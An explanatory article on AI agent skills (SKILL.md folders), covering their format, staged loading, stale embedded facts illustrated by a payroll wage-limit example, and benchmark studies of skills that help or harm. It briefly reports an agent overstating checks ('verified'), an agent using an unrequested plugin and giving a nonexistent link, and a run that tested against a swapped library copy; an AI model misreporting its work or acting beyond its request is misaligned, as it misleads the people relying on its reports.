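# Agent skills: packaged procedures for AI agents, and why they are not evidence of current facts

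## What an agent skill is and how an agent uses one

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent reads when a task calls for them. The folder always contains a text file named SKILL.md and may also contain scripts and reference documents. People write skills to record how they want a job done, such as filling in a PDF form or laying out a report in a company's house style, so that they don't have to explain it in every conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, and agents from many other companies now read it.

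An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, for example to read files, run commands or search. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the model receives an observation, reasons about it and acts, and the result of the action becomes the next observation. All of this passes through the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time, including its standing instructions, the conversation so far and any files it has opened. Developers measure that text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A heading, one sentence and a four-line code sample take about 50 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices*. A skill shares this limited space with everything else the agent needs, so much of the format's design is meant to keep text out of the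 window until the agent has a use for it.

### The parts of a skill

SKILL.md opens with a short header in YAML, a plain notation of field names and values. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires two fields, a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters, uses only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover both what the skill does and when to use it; the maintainers give "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor one. An author can also add a licence, system requirements, an experimental list of pre-approved tools, and free-form metadata such as a version number or the author's name. The format has no field for the date when somebody last checked the contents.

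The body follows the header and is ordinary formatted text, with no rules about its form. The maintainers suggest including step-by-step instructions, sample inputs and outputs, and common edge cases, and they recommend keeping the body under 500 lines and 5,000 tokens. Most public skills are much shorter. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, collected 138,133 different SKILL.md files from public repositories and found a median body of 169 lines.

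Anything longer belongs in separate files. By convention these sit in three subfolders: scripts for code the agent can run, references for documentation it can read, and assets for templates, images and data such as lookup tables. Anthropic's current documentation, *Agent Skills*, describes instructions as good for flexible guidance, code for reliability, and resources "for factual lookup". So the format is designed to hold facts as well as methods.

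### Loading in stages: the PDF skill

An agent does not read a skill all at once. It sees the name and description at startup, the body when a task matches, and the other files only when it needs them. The standard's term for this is progressive disclosure, and Anthropic's own PDF skill shows how it works. A copy that a user's installer fetched on January 30, 2026 looked like this:

```
pdf/
  SKILL.md        294 lines
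  forms.md        205 lines
  reference.md    612 lines
  LICENSE.txt
  scripts/        Python programs
```

At startup the agent sees only the skill's name, "pdf", and a two-sentence description in its system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. The description covers what the toolkit is for (extracting text and tables, creating, merging and splitting documents, and handling forms) and when to use it. Such an entry takes up about 100 tokens, so an agent with a hundred skills uses about 10,000 tokens on these entries. Loading a hundred skill bodies of the maximum recommended length would take half a million.

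Suppose a user uploads an application form and asks the agent to fill it in. The model itself compares the request with the skill descriptions in its prompt and judges whether one fits. OpenAI's instructions to its Codex coding agent, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), call the description the "primary trigger signal" and suggest asking the user a brief question when in doubt. A vague description can therefore leave a good skill unused. Zhang and colleagues found that 52.3% of the skill files they studied gave no guidance on when to use the skill. They also ran a keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills, using queries built from repository metadata. The search ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its description had none of the defects they looked for, and 82.6% when it had at least one. The gap is modest, and they caution that a model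 choosing among descriptions may do better or worse than a keyword search.

Once the PDF skill looks relevant, the agent runs a shell command that prints SKILL.md, and the 294 lines enter its context. Most of them are short recipes for merging, splitting, rotating and so on. Near the top, Anthropic directs anyone filling in a form to forms.md, so the agent opens that file too. Had the user asked for a summary of the text, the agent would have had no reason to open it. The form guide then lays down an order of work for PDFs that have fillable fields:

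1. Run a script that checks whether the PDF has fillable fields at all.
2. If it does, run a second script, which writes out a list of the fields with each one's identifier, page, position and type.
3. Convert the pages to images and look at them to work out what each field is for.
4. Write the intended values into a file, using the identifiers from step 2.
5. Run the script that fills in the form. It checks the identifiers and values and prints an error message for any that are invalid, which the agent corrects before trying again.

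If the form is only a flat image, the guide gives a different procedure. The agent estimates a rectangle for each label and each blank, a script checks that no two rectangles overlap, and a second script draws them on the page in red and blue. The agent has to look at the marked-up page before it writes anything.

When the agent runs one of a skill's scripts, the code stays on disk and only the output enters the context. Anthropic points out in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) that the agent can list a PDF form's fields with neither the script nor the PDF in its context, and that code gives the same result each time, which a model generating text may not.

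Products differ in how they use skills. The specification assumes that an agent loads all of SKILL.md once it has chosen a skill, whereas OpenAI instructs Codex to read "only enough to follow the workflow". Microsoft's agent framework gives the model one function for loading a skill and another for reading its extra files, and its documentation describes a version that could not yet run scripts. Different agents can therefore receive different text from the same skill folder.

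### Origin and spread

Anthropic announced skills on October 16, 2025, in *Introducing Agent Skills*. Willison writes in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP* (2025) that he had reverse-engineered the feature and written about it the Friday before, and that the files he extracted included the PDF skill. Barry Zhang of Anthropic traced the idea to a prototype he had built to show that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, could do general work. In a comment that Willison quoted, Zhang wrote that his team realised a file system and a command line "were all we needed".

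Two months later, on December 18, Anthropic published the format as an open standard. It announced this in *Skills for organizations, partners, the ecosystem*, along with a directory of skills from companies such as Notion, Figma and Atlassian. OpenAI had already adopted the format, since Willison's extract from Codex dates from December 13. In a note the day after the announcement, Willison called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also "heavily under-specified". Its brevity probably helped it spread, since a product needs little more than the ability to read files to support it. By April 2026, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 compatible products, including OpenAI Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

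Public registries, where people find and install skills, grew at the same time. In May 2026 Zhou and colleagues put the largest, SkillsMP, at more than 700,000 skills, and four others at 40,000 to 300,000 each. In June the registry skills.sh showed 126,800 installations of the PDF skill.

### How skills differ from tools, standing instructions and retrieved documents

A tool is a single operation that the agent can call, such as a web search or a database query. According to Zhou and colleagues, a tool specifies what can be done, and a skill adds when to do it, in what order, and what to do when a step fails. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another survey, compares a tool to a system call and a skill to a library routine. The PDF skill needs a tool, the command line, to do anything, and it adds the sequence of steps and the checks.

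Many coding agents also load a standing instruction file at the start of every session in a project, whether or not the task needs it. Anthropic's *Skills overview* makes the same distinction between skills and its "projects" feature, which keeps background material permanently loaded in certain chats. A standing file suits rules that always apply, such as which language to write comments in, but a form-filling procedure would waste space there most of the time.

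Retrieved documents are harder to distinguish from skills, because both enter the context as text in the middle of a task. Zhou and colleagues call both "active knowledge", meaning knowledge that an agent obtains while it runs rather than through training. But the two differ in how current they are. A page fetched today from a maintained source will usually reflect that source's current state, apart from any lag in the search index. A skill opened today reflects the day its author last edited it or, for an installed copy, the day somebody installed or last updated it. Agents also consult a retrieved page for information, whereas they follow a skill as instructions.

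### Procedural and declarative knowledge in one file

Psychologists distinguish procedural knowledge, knowing how to do something, from declarative knowledge, knowing that something is true. Jiang and colleagues borrow the distinction from ACT-R, John Anderson's theory of human cognition, and classify skills as procedural memory. They say skills encode how to act, while an agent's other memory systems store observations and facts.

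That description fits the purpose of skills well, but not everything in them. The PDF skill does contain pure procedure, such as Anthropic's instruction "Inspect the marked-up page before writing on it." Somebody might have a better idea, but no outside source could show the instruction to be false. The same folder also contains statements about software, most of which other people maintain: that the library pdfplumber has a function named extract_text, that the program pdftotext keeps a page's layout when run with a certain option, and that the JavaScript library pdf-lib carries an MIT licence. Such statements are embedded facts, meaning claims about the world outside the skill that can become false even if nobody changes the file.

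A single line in a skill often contains both a recommendation and a factual claim. For example, a quick-reference table at the end of SKILL.md recommends pdfplumber for extracting tables and gives the command for it. The recommendation is the skill owner's choice, while the command is a claim about how pdfplumber works now. The line doesn't mark this difference for the agent.

The PDF libraries change slowly, and if one of them renamed a function, the agent would probably get an error message and look for the cause. Other skills hold facts that change faster and can become outdated without causing an error. For example, one of the sample layouts Anthropic gives skill authors is a data-analysis skill with separate reference files on a company's finance, sales, product and marketing data, including where to find billing metrics. If the finance team changes what it counts as revenue, a query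 based on the old description may still run but calculate revenue the old way.

### What loading does not do

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, a function C: O × G → {0,1} that takes the agent's current observations and its goal and returns whether the skill is appropriate. π is the policy, the instructions or code that produce actions. T is a condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which an agent calls the skill. Because C takes observations as input, it could in principle return 0 when a change in the world has made the skill inappropriate. In the SKILL.md format, the description serves as C. It is fixed text that the agent compares with the user's request, so a request to fill in a form matches the PDF skill equally well whether or not the skill's commands still work.

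The later stages add no such test. The shell command prints the file unchanged. The standard's validator, skills-ref, checks that the header is valid and that names follow the rules, and Microsoft's framework checks a skill's format and resources before offering it to the model. A skill that sends the agent to a web service that has since closed could pass both checks. Anthropic advises authors to leave out information that will go out of date, and review tools exist that look for malicious code and other defects, but neither the advice nor the tools are part of loading a skill.

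An agent can still find an error itself by comparing a statement in the skill with a live source, one that somebody keeps current. How easily it can do so depends on the product. In Claude Code, a skill's scripts have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Through Anthropic's API, they run in a sealed container with no network access, so they cannot look up a current figure. Either way, a lookup happens only if the skill's author asked for it or the agent decides to do it. Otherwise, loading the skill puts its text into the agent's context as the author left it, and no step checks whether it is still true.

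## A payroll skill with last year's figure in it

The skill below is invented, but its tax figures are real. In this example, the payroll manager of a US company wrote it in November 2025, when every number in it was correct.

```
---
name: monthly-payroll
description: Calculates tax withholding for US salaried staff.
  Use when preparing a monthly pay run.
---
1. Load this month's gross pay and each employee's wages
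   for the year so far.
2. Withhold Social Security tax at 6.2% until the employee's
   wages for the year reach $176,100, then stop.
3. Withhold Medicare tax at 1.45% on all wages, plus 0.9% on
   wages above $200,000.
4. Send the pay register to the finance lead. Pay nobody until
   the lead approves it.
```

(The example omits income tax to keep it short.) The line that causes trouble is step 2. American employers withhold Social Security tax, which funds public pensions, only on wages up to an annual limit, and they pay a matching amount themselves. In 2025 the limit was $176,100. On October 24 of that year the Social Security Administration (2025) announced that it would rise to $184,500 for 2026. The Social Security Administration's *Contribution and Benefit Base*, a web page with every limit since 1937, now gives $192,300 for 2027. The rate is 6.2% in all three years, so the cost of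 using the old limit is easy to work out:

| Wages paid in | Limit | Most tax one employee can owe | Shortfall if the agent stops at $176,100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $176,100 | $10,918.20 | none |
| 2026 | $184,500 | $11,439.00 | $520.80 |
| 2027 | $192,300 | $11,922.60 | $1,004.40 |

Bloomberg Law's *Social Security Wage Base Rising to $184,500 for 2026* (2025) also gives these maximum tax figures for 2025 and 2026. The employer's matching payment is short too, so the total missing in 2026 is $1,041.60 for each employee who earns $184,500 or more.

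Someone who earns $20,000 a month has earned $160,000 by the end of August 2026, and September's pay brings the total to $180,000. An agent following the skill taxes only the first $16,100 of September's pay and withholds $998.20, when it should tax the whole $20,000 and withhold $1,240. In October it withholds nothing, when it should tax another $4,500 and withhold $279. The differences of $241.80 and $279 add up to the $520.80 in the table.

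From January to August, though, the agent's results are correct, so a test of the skill in March would have found no error. The year-end checks don't catch the mistake either. The IRS's *Publication 15*, a federal tax guide for employers, advises them to check that no employee's Social Security wages on the annual W-2 form exceed the limit, and $176,100 passes because it is too low. The guide also advises employers to compare their W-2s with their quarterly returns, but these would match because both would contain the same error.

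According to the IRS, an employer that withheld too little tax owes the underpayment but may recover the employee's share from later pay. Late deposits carry a penalty of 2% to 10%, or 15% if the tax is still unpaid more than ten days after an official notice. A company with twenty such employees would owe $20,832 before penalties and have to file a separate correction for each quarterly return that contained the mistake.

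### Why rereading the file does not help

The method in step 2 is still right (withhold 6.2% up to the limit, then stop), but the figure for the limit is wrong. An agent that opens the file in September 2026 can't tell this from the text.

Let T be the text of step 2. Let U mean that the limit has stayed unchanged since the last edit, and C that it has changed. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should alter a probability, then gives:

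P(U | T) / P(C | T) = [P(T | U) / P(T | C)] × [P(U) / P(C)]

The first bracket on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable this text is if the limit stayed the same with how probable it is if the limit changed. The manager finished writing in November 2025, so nothing that happened in January 2026 could have affected the text. The two probabilities are therefore equal, and the ratio is 1. After reading the file, the agent should assign the same odds that the limit still holds as it would for any wage limit of that age.

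An official table is different because somebody updates it when the limit changes. Suppose the agent starts out giving a 50% chance that $176,100 is still the limit, and that an official page has a wrong number, or the agent misreads it, one time in a thousand. If the page shows a different figure, that chance drops to 0.1%.

The ratio of 1 doesn't hold when an author knows about a change before it takes effect, and this example comes close to that case. The 2026 limit was public when the manager wrote the skill, so a more careful manager could have included both years. But nobody could have included 2027's. The Society of Actuaries' *Social Security Changes for 2026* explains that the 2027 limit depends on the national average wage for 2025, which the government could calculate only in 2026, after employers had filed their wage reports.

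Confident wording doesn't change the ratio. If the manager had added "checked against the official table" to step 2, an agent would have better reason to think the figure was right in November 2025, but not that it still applied in January. Finding $176,100 in five other skills would also add little if their authors all took it from the same 2025 announcement.

What remains is a product of two numbers:

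P(line is right today) = a × s

Here *a* is the probability that the author had the fact right at the last edit, and *s* is the probability that the fact has not changed since. The formula ignores the rare case where a wrong figure becomes right by luck. A careful author can bring *a* close to 1 but cannot affect *s*.

### How fast a line goes out of date

To estimate *s*, assume that a fact changes at random moments, on average λ times a year. The chance that it goes *t* years without changing is then e^(−λt). At half a change per year, a line that was right when written has a 61% chance of still being right a year later. If a skill contains ten such lines and they change independently, the chance that all ten are still right is 0.61^10, which is under 1%.

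| Age of the skill | One line still holds | All ten lines still hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 96% | 66% |
| 6 months | 78% | 8% |
| 1 year | 61% | 0.7% |
| 2 years | 37% | under 0.01% |

These figures are upper limits because they assume the author got every fact right. If the author gets 90% right, the 61% for a year-old line falls to 55%. Raising the author's accuracy to 99% adds only about five points, and nothing the author does before publishing can take the figure above 61%.

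The rate of half a change a year is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic. Osmani (2026) makes a similar point without numbers in *Audit your Agent files*, a guide for programmers, writing that a coding agent's configuration "has a half-life". At the assumed rate, that half-life would be about 17 months. The assumption that lines change independently also favors the argument, since US payroll figures tend to change together on January 1. If all ten lines always changed on the same day, the chance that all ten hold would be the same as for one line, 61%. A real skill falls somewhere between these two cases.

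The wage limit changes on January 1 rather than at random, and the Social Security Administration's table shows a change in 52 of the last 55 years, all but 2010, 2011 and 2016. So the age of the file matters less than whether a January 1 has passed since the edit. A skill edited on December 20 will probably be wrong in under two weeks, while one edited on January 2 will be correct for almost a year. Past rates of change can also mislead. The limit stayed at $3,000 from 1937 to 1950, so someone estimating in 1950 would have guessed that it hardly ever changed. Since the 1970s, wage growth has driven most of the increases automatically.

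Dating the figure would have helped, because "the 2025 limit is $176,100" stays true after the limit changes. The IRS dates the limits in its staff procedure manual, which lists them in a table by year; one revision added the row for 2026 and removed the one for 2016. A clerk can see when the table lacks the year they need, but the undated figure in step 2 of the payroll skill looks usable to an agent.

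### What the payroll manager can and cannot decide

Some lines of the skill are true because they state the company's own decisions, such as which report format to use or what day to run the payroll. If the manager writes that nobody gets paid until the finance lead approves the register, that is the rule, and an agent has no outside source to check it against. The agent should follow it even if it thinks a different approval process would be faster.

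The manager does not set the wage limit. A useful test for any line in the skill is what would happen if its owner changed it. Naming a different approver changes who has to approve, but replacing $176,100 with $200,000 leaves the actual limit the same and only changes how far off the skill's figure is.

The instruction in step 2 to stop at a limit describes tax law, which Congress can change. Medicare tax also had a wage limit, $135,000 in 1993, but has had none since 1994. If a 1993 payroll manual told clerks to stop withholding Medicare tax at the limit, both its method and its number would have been wrong the next year. So when an agent sorts a skill into choices and facts, any method set by someone outside the company belongs with the facts.

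A skill can also go stale when its owner changes a decision. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026), in *Agent skills*, warns that skills can become outdated if the underlying workflow, policy or system changes. If the company named a new approver by email in June and nobody edited the skill, step 4 is stale as well. Here, though, the agent can settle the matter by asking the owner. Until it hears otherwise, it has good reason to follow the file, because the owner put the instruction there to be followed.

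A skill that forbids lookups is a harder case. A company might have sensible reasons for the ban, such as wanting to reproduce every pay run exactly. An agent should respect it, since the company decides whether to allow access to outside sources during payroll. The agent should still report that the limit dates from 2025, because the company's right to choose the inputs doesn't make them current.

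### How an agent should report the figure

Suppose the agent has prepared the September 2026 payroll and now has to tell the finance lead what it did. A bad report would be:

> Social Security tax applied up to the wage limit of $176,100 (verified).

The finance lead will take "verified" to mean that the agent looked at something official, when all it did was open the skill. The word also discourages the one person in the process who might have checked. If the agent had no way to look the figure up, a better report would be:

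> I stopped Social Security tax at $176,100. That figure comes from the monthly-payroll skill, last edited in November 2025, and I could not check it. The limit usually rises each January, so could you confirm the 2026 figure before approving pay for anyone who has earned more than $176,100 this year?

If it did have access, it can do better still:

> I stopped Social Security tax at $184,500, the limit for wages paid in 2026, which I got today from the Social Security Administration's website. The payroll skill has the 2025 limit, $176,100, so step 2 needs correcting.

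Both of the better versions give a source and a date, so the reader can judge the number. The source matters partly because the user may not know that a skill was involved. Yohannan (2026), in *Agents will find your docs. Have you checked if they're still right?*, describes testing the setup process for CircleCI, a service for building and testing software. Claude used a CircleCI plugin that Yohannan had installed earlier, although nobody had asked it to, and gave a web address that does not exist. A user who clicks on a dead link will notice the error, but is unlikely to notice that a wage limit is $8,400 too low, so the agent has to say where the figure came from.

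The only date the agent can find for a skill may be the day it was installed. A skill written in 2025 and installed in June 2026 can then look three months old in September. If that is the only date it has, the agent should call it the installation date.

An agent can also misread the live source. In late 2026 the Social Security Administration's page opens with the 2027 limit, and the 2026 figure appears further down in the table. An agent preparing December's pay that takes the first number on the page would use $192,300 and withhold up to $483.60 too much from a high earner, which the employer would have to pay back. Giving the year along with the figure, as in the last example, makes this mistake easy to spot.

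### When the model's own knowledge is older than the skill

Ignoring the skill could lead to a larger error, because the agent may fall back on what the model learned in training, which can be older. A model whose training text ended in the summer of 2024 would probably give the 2024 limit, $168,600. Using that limit in 2026 would leave a high earner's withholding $985.80 short, almost twice the error that the skill causes.

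The objection is right that the newer of two old records of the same fact is more likely to be correct, and some authors write skills for this reason. According to Digital Magazin's *Android Skills*, a report on an August 2026 Google post, Google considers a new official skill for Android developers only where it can verify a gap in what the leading models know. By then it had published about twenty, on fast-changing subjects such as a new version of Android's build tools, and it plans to retire them as models and official tools catch up.

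But a newer record can still be out of date, and the skill isn't always the newer one. A model trained on text from 2026 may well know the $184,500 limit, which would make the payroll skill older than the model's knowledge. An agent that notices its own knowledge disagrees with the skill has a good reason to look the figure up. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model and the manager may both have learned the number from the same announcement.

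An agent also cannot reliably project the new figure from the trend, such as the limit's 4.8% rise for 2026, which was in line with average wages. The trustees of Social Security had far better data, and their main projection for 2027 was $190,200. HRMorning's *SSA Bumps Up Social Security Taxable Wage Base For 2027* (2026) notes that this was $2,100 too low. In payroll, that error would be $130.20 for each high earner and the same amount for the employer.

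### Which facts are worth checking

Checking every line of every skill on every run would be slow and expensive, and much of the effort would go to waste. An agent, or the person configuring it, can rank the lines instead. A check is worth making when

(chance the fact has changed) × (cost of acting on the old value) > (cost of checking)

Once a January has passed since the skill was last edited, there is about a 95% chance that the wage limit has changed. With twenty high earners, using the old limit costs $20,832, so the expected loss from not checking is around $19,700. Checking only requires loading one web page, and because the limit changes on a known date, one check after New Year normally covers the whole year.

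The 6.2% rate rarely changes, but an error in it would affect every employee in every pay run. Suppose the company pays $5 million in taxable wages and the rate has a 1% chance of changing in a given year. An error of one percentage point would cost $50,000 on the employees' side alone, so the expected loss is $500. That is still enough to justify checking the same page once a year.

Other facts are not worth checking in advance. If the skill also said which menu in the payroll software contains the export button, that line might go out of date every few months, but an agent that opened the wrong menu would notice at once and try another, losing only a few seconds. It is more useful to check facts like the wage limit, because a wrong figure still produces plausible results.

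An agent could leave the wage limit unchecked until someone has earned more than $176,100 that year, because the limit has no effect on pay runs before then. Osmani audits his instructions every few weeks, running a built-in Claude command called /doctor and making each one "earn its place again". That works for lines that have become useless or redundant. But the wage limit would pass such an audit unless the auditor also looked up the current figure, since the skill clearly needs a limit.

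### Skills that somebody tests

The likelihood argument assumes that nothing connected the file to the outside world after its last edit. That assumption fails if a program regularly tests the skill against a live source. In that case, the skill's presence is evidence about the fact.

Suppose a program compares step 2 with the official table every night, withdraws the skill if they differ, catches 95% of changes and never raises a false alarm. The skill is then certain to remain available if the limit is unchanged, and has a 5% chance of remaining available if the limit has changed. Its availability now has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.05 = 20, which raises a line's chance of still being correct from 61% to about 97%. The chance that the line is out of date also now depends on the time since the last successful test.

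The evidence comes from the test and its record. If a colleague copied the payroll skill to a laptop in the spring, the copy would have the same words but no nightly program to test it, and an agent reading it would be back at 61% or less. To rely on the test, the agent needs to know that it exists, when it last passed and which lines it covers.

Some experimental evidence supports this kind of testing. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) compared skills before and after changes in their environment, using four task settings and two models. Skills that had been useful could leave an agent more than 10 percentage points worse off than having no skill. An automated method that replayed checks saved from earlier successful runs, then repaired whatever had gone wrong, improved accuracy by up to 67 points over continuing with the stale skill, though the typical gain was smaller. An agent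 could also go on completing a task just as often while the savings from the skill shrank, so a test that measures only task success can miss a stale line.

The same weakness is easier to see in the payroll skill. A monthly test on an employee earning $5,000 a month would pass all year with the old limit in place. To catch the error, the test has to compare the limit with the official figure for the current year, or calculate a full year's tax for someone who earns more than the limit.

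## Skills that help on average and cause failures in particular tasks

The payroll skill had one wrong line, but a company that deleted the whole file would also lose its approval step and its written record of how to run payroll. Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on how often it helps and how often it does damage. Since early 2026 several research groups have measured both.

### How much skills help

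*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 84 tasks in 11 fields, including finance, healthcare and manufacturing. Each task runs in a container, an isolated computer environment that starts in the same state every time, and a script checks whether the agent's output passes. The instructions never mention a skill, so the agent has to notice that one is available. Li and colleagues ran the tasks with no skills, with curated skills (checked by reviewers) and with skills that the agent first had to write itself. They collected 7,308 valid runs across seven pairings of a model with an agent program.

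Curated skills raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding. All seven pairings improved, by 13.6 to 23.3 points. The gain varied much more by field. In healthcare the pass rate rose from 34.2% to 86.1%, but in software engineering it rose only from 34.4% to 38.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that training data contains plenty of programming but much less about subjects like harmonizing clinical data, so skills help more with those subjects.

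Newer models still benefit from skills. In a later edition of SkillsBench, with 87 tasks and 18 pairings that include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. These models passed more tasks without skills than the earlier ones did, but skills added about as much as before. *Learning by Doing* (2026) tests three more recent models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on three other benchmarks. In six of the nine comparisons, the model did better with skills at its lowest reasoning effort than without them at its highest.

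Some of the largest gains in SkillsBench came from skills that contain facts. In one task, the agent analyzes hedge funds' holdings from the reports they file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). No model in the later edition completed it without a skill. With a skill that documents the web addresses of the SEC's data service and the layout of the filings, 68.5% of runs passed. In another task, finding rivers at risk of flooding, the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5% with a skill that names the US Geological Survey's standard statistical distribution. If the SEC reorganized its data service, much of the gain on the first task would probably disappear.

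These results are close to a best case. Reviewers required the skills to be free of errors, and Li and colleagues picked skills from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark's skills average 10.1 on their 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. In ordinary use, an agent also has to find the right skill. *SkillSeek* (2026) reports, citing Liu and colleagues, that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 51.2% of tasks with curated skills but 40.1% when the skills came from searching a pool of 34,000.

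### Skills that models write for themselves

In the first edition of SkillsBench, agents that wrote their own skills before starting a task scored 1.3 points lower on average than agents with no skills. For the later edition, Li and colleagues had one session write the skills and a fresh session use them. On the three pairings they tested, pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than without skills.

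In several of the runs examined, the second session never opened the new skills. In others, it relied on a wrong statement in them. For a task that involved calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan, the agent that wrote the skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimeters, and included a script to convert them. In both later attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill for the same task includes a warning against assuming millimeters. Ten days after these runs, the maintainers changed the checking script to accept the millimeter reading as well, so the scan may have been ambiguous, but the agent's skill still presented a guess about the units as fact.

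Models write better skills when they have evidence to work from. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, built skills from records of five earlier runs and varied how many of the five had succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, OpenAI's Codex passed 59.4% of attempts without skills, 75.5% with skills built from five successful runs, and 51.6% with skills built from five failed ones. The skills in *Learning by Doing* also came from runs that had passed a check. *Skill∞* (2026) improves skills over repeated rounds, and with GPT-5.6 Luna its skills scored 66.5% on SkillsBench, compared with 61.2% for the human-curated skills. A model can write a useful skill, but it seems to need more than its own first idea of how the task works.

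### Little gain in software engineering

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers only programming. It pairs each of 49 public skills with a real GitHub project fixed at one version, and has about 565 tasks in total. Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task with and without the matching skill. The average pass rate was 89.8% without skills and 91.0% with them. Of the 49 skills, 39 did not change the pass rate on their tasks. For 24 of those 39, the agent passed every task without the skill, so the pass rate could not rise.

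Seven skills raised the pass rate and three lowered it, but most skills were tested on only 10 to 14 tasks, with one verdict per task under each condition. The best skill, on calculating financial risk, raised the pass rate by 30 percentage points, which is three tasks out of ten. With each of the three skills that lowered the pass rate, the agent passed one fewer task overall. Across the whole benchmark, the agent passed seven more of the 565 tasks with skills. An agent can fail one more task by chance, so the pass rates alone are weak evidence that those three skills did harm.

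The effect on token use was much larger. On average the agent used 10.5% more tokens with a skill, but the change for individual skills ranged from a 78% decrease to a 451% increase. The largest increase came from a skill for monitoring traffic between services. The agent passed all 12 of the skill's tasks either way, but used about 733,000 tokens per task with the skill and 133,000 without it.

Han and colleagues traced what the agent did for one of the harmful skills, which covers Linkerd, a program that manages and secures connections between the services in a cluster of computers. The task was to write two configuration entries letting only identified callers reach a service that uses the gRPC protocol. Without the skill, the agent completed the task correctly, using version v1beta3 of Linkerd's configuration format for the main entry and setting the protocol to gRPC.

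One of the skill's seven templates shows exactly the two kinds of entry the task needed, but it uses version v1beta1 and sets the protocol to HTTP/1. The agent copied both values. It then invented a configuration field that exists in no version of Linkerd, apparently while trying to fit the template's several authorization methods to the task, and added an unrequested network rule.

The two copied values were wrong in different ways. The version number is an embedded fact that a new Linkerd release can make stale. HTTP/1 is a valid setting for other services, so updating the skill would not have made it right for this one. In the payroll example, the model's own knowledge might have been older than the skill. Here the model already had the right answer, and the template replaced it with a wrong one.

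### When a failure can be blamed on the skill

An agent that fails with a skill loaded might have failed anyway, because the model is too weak for the task, the instructions are impossible to follow, or the checking script is faulty. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares pairs of runs that share the same task, model, agent program, files and checking script, and differ only in the skill. If the run with the suspect skill fails and the other passes, the task is solvable under those conditions and the skill is the main remaining difference.

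They took 84 tasks from SkillsBench and 490 from SWE-Skills-Bench. For each curated skill, they searched two public registries and kept up to five skills whose names and descriptions were similar enough to the original's, so a task could have up to six skills. Comparing each of the six with using no skill gives 6 pairs, and comparing each with the other five gives 30 more. Across 574 tasks, that makes 20,664 possible pairs.

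Running the tasks produced 665 candidate cases. In 315 of them, the agent failed with the suspect skill and passed in the reference run. In the other 350, it passed both times but used more tokens and more time with the suspect skill, and at least one of the two more than doubled. Dong and colleagues then removed duplicates, cases with too little evidence, and cases where the checking script had probably rejected a valid answer. They read the remaining cases and agreed on one cause for each. This left 307 cases, 125 of them failures and 182 of them cases of excess token and time use.

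Reading the runs was necessary because an agent doesn't always get the same result on the same task. If it passes a task with probability p whether or not it has the skill, the chance that it fails with the skill and passes without it is p(1 − p). At a pass rate of 50%, that would happen in a quarter of all pairs of runs even if the skill were harmless. A passing run without the skill shows that the agent can do the task, but someone has to read the steps in both runs to connect the failure to something in the skill.

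Only 38 of the 125 failures had a reference run without a skill. In the other 87, the agent failed with one skill and passed with another. These cases show that the first skill was worse than an available alternative, but the agent might also have failed with no skill. The 38 are therefore more relevant to deciding whether to use skills, while all 125 can help in choosing between two similar skills.

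### What went wrong in the 307 cases

In most of the failures the agent understood the job and got a required detail wrong.

| What happened in the run with the suspect skill | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent did something the task required, but did it wrongly | 46 |
| The agent left out something the task required | 36 |
| The agent spent so long on the skill's procedure that it never finished | 4 |
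| The agent put its output in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent worked in a software environment that did not match the checker's | 13 |
| The agent applied a skill to a task outside its scope | 2 |

Dong and colleagues classify the 86 cases in the first three rows as faults in carrying out the task. In one case, the agent had to enter net exports as a percentage of GDP in a spreadsheet. With the suspect skill, it entered (exports − imports) / GDP, so every value was about 100 times too small. In the reference run, it multiplied by 100. The skill's topic was right, and a ratio is a valid way to express the same quantity, but the task had asked for percentages.

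A skill that contains nothing false can still lead an agent to omit something. In one task, the agent had to build a program that answers questions from a set of documents and lets the user change four kinds of setting, including which language model the program uses. The skill's example showed how to expose only the other three, and the agent left out the model setting.

The environment cases are especially relevant to whether an agent's report that it tested its work can be trusted. One task was to add a file to openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets. The project's copy of the library was too old to run on the installed version of Python. With the suspect skill, the agent installed a modern copy elsewhere, removed the project's copy from Python's search path, and checked its work against the new copy. The checking script used the project's copy, so the file failed. In the reference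 run, the agent repaired the outdated line in the project. The agent with the suspect skill could truthfully have reported that it had tested the file, even though it used the wrong copy of the library.

Excess cost usually came from extra work, and less often from the length of the skill. Dong and colleagues attributed 114 of the 182 cases to excessive procedure: 67 to repeated tests and checks after the work was done, 30 to needlessly elaborate ways of producing the output, and 17 to too much exploring beforehand. Another 46 came from the added text, nearly always the body of SKILL.md, and 22 from installing or repairing software that the skill led the agent to use. All of these runs passed, so a benchmark that counts only passes would not show the excess cost.

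### Relevant skills and correct ones

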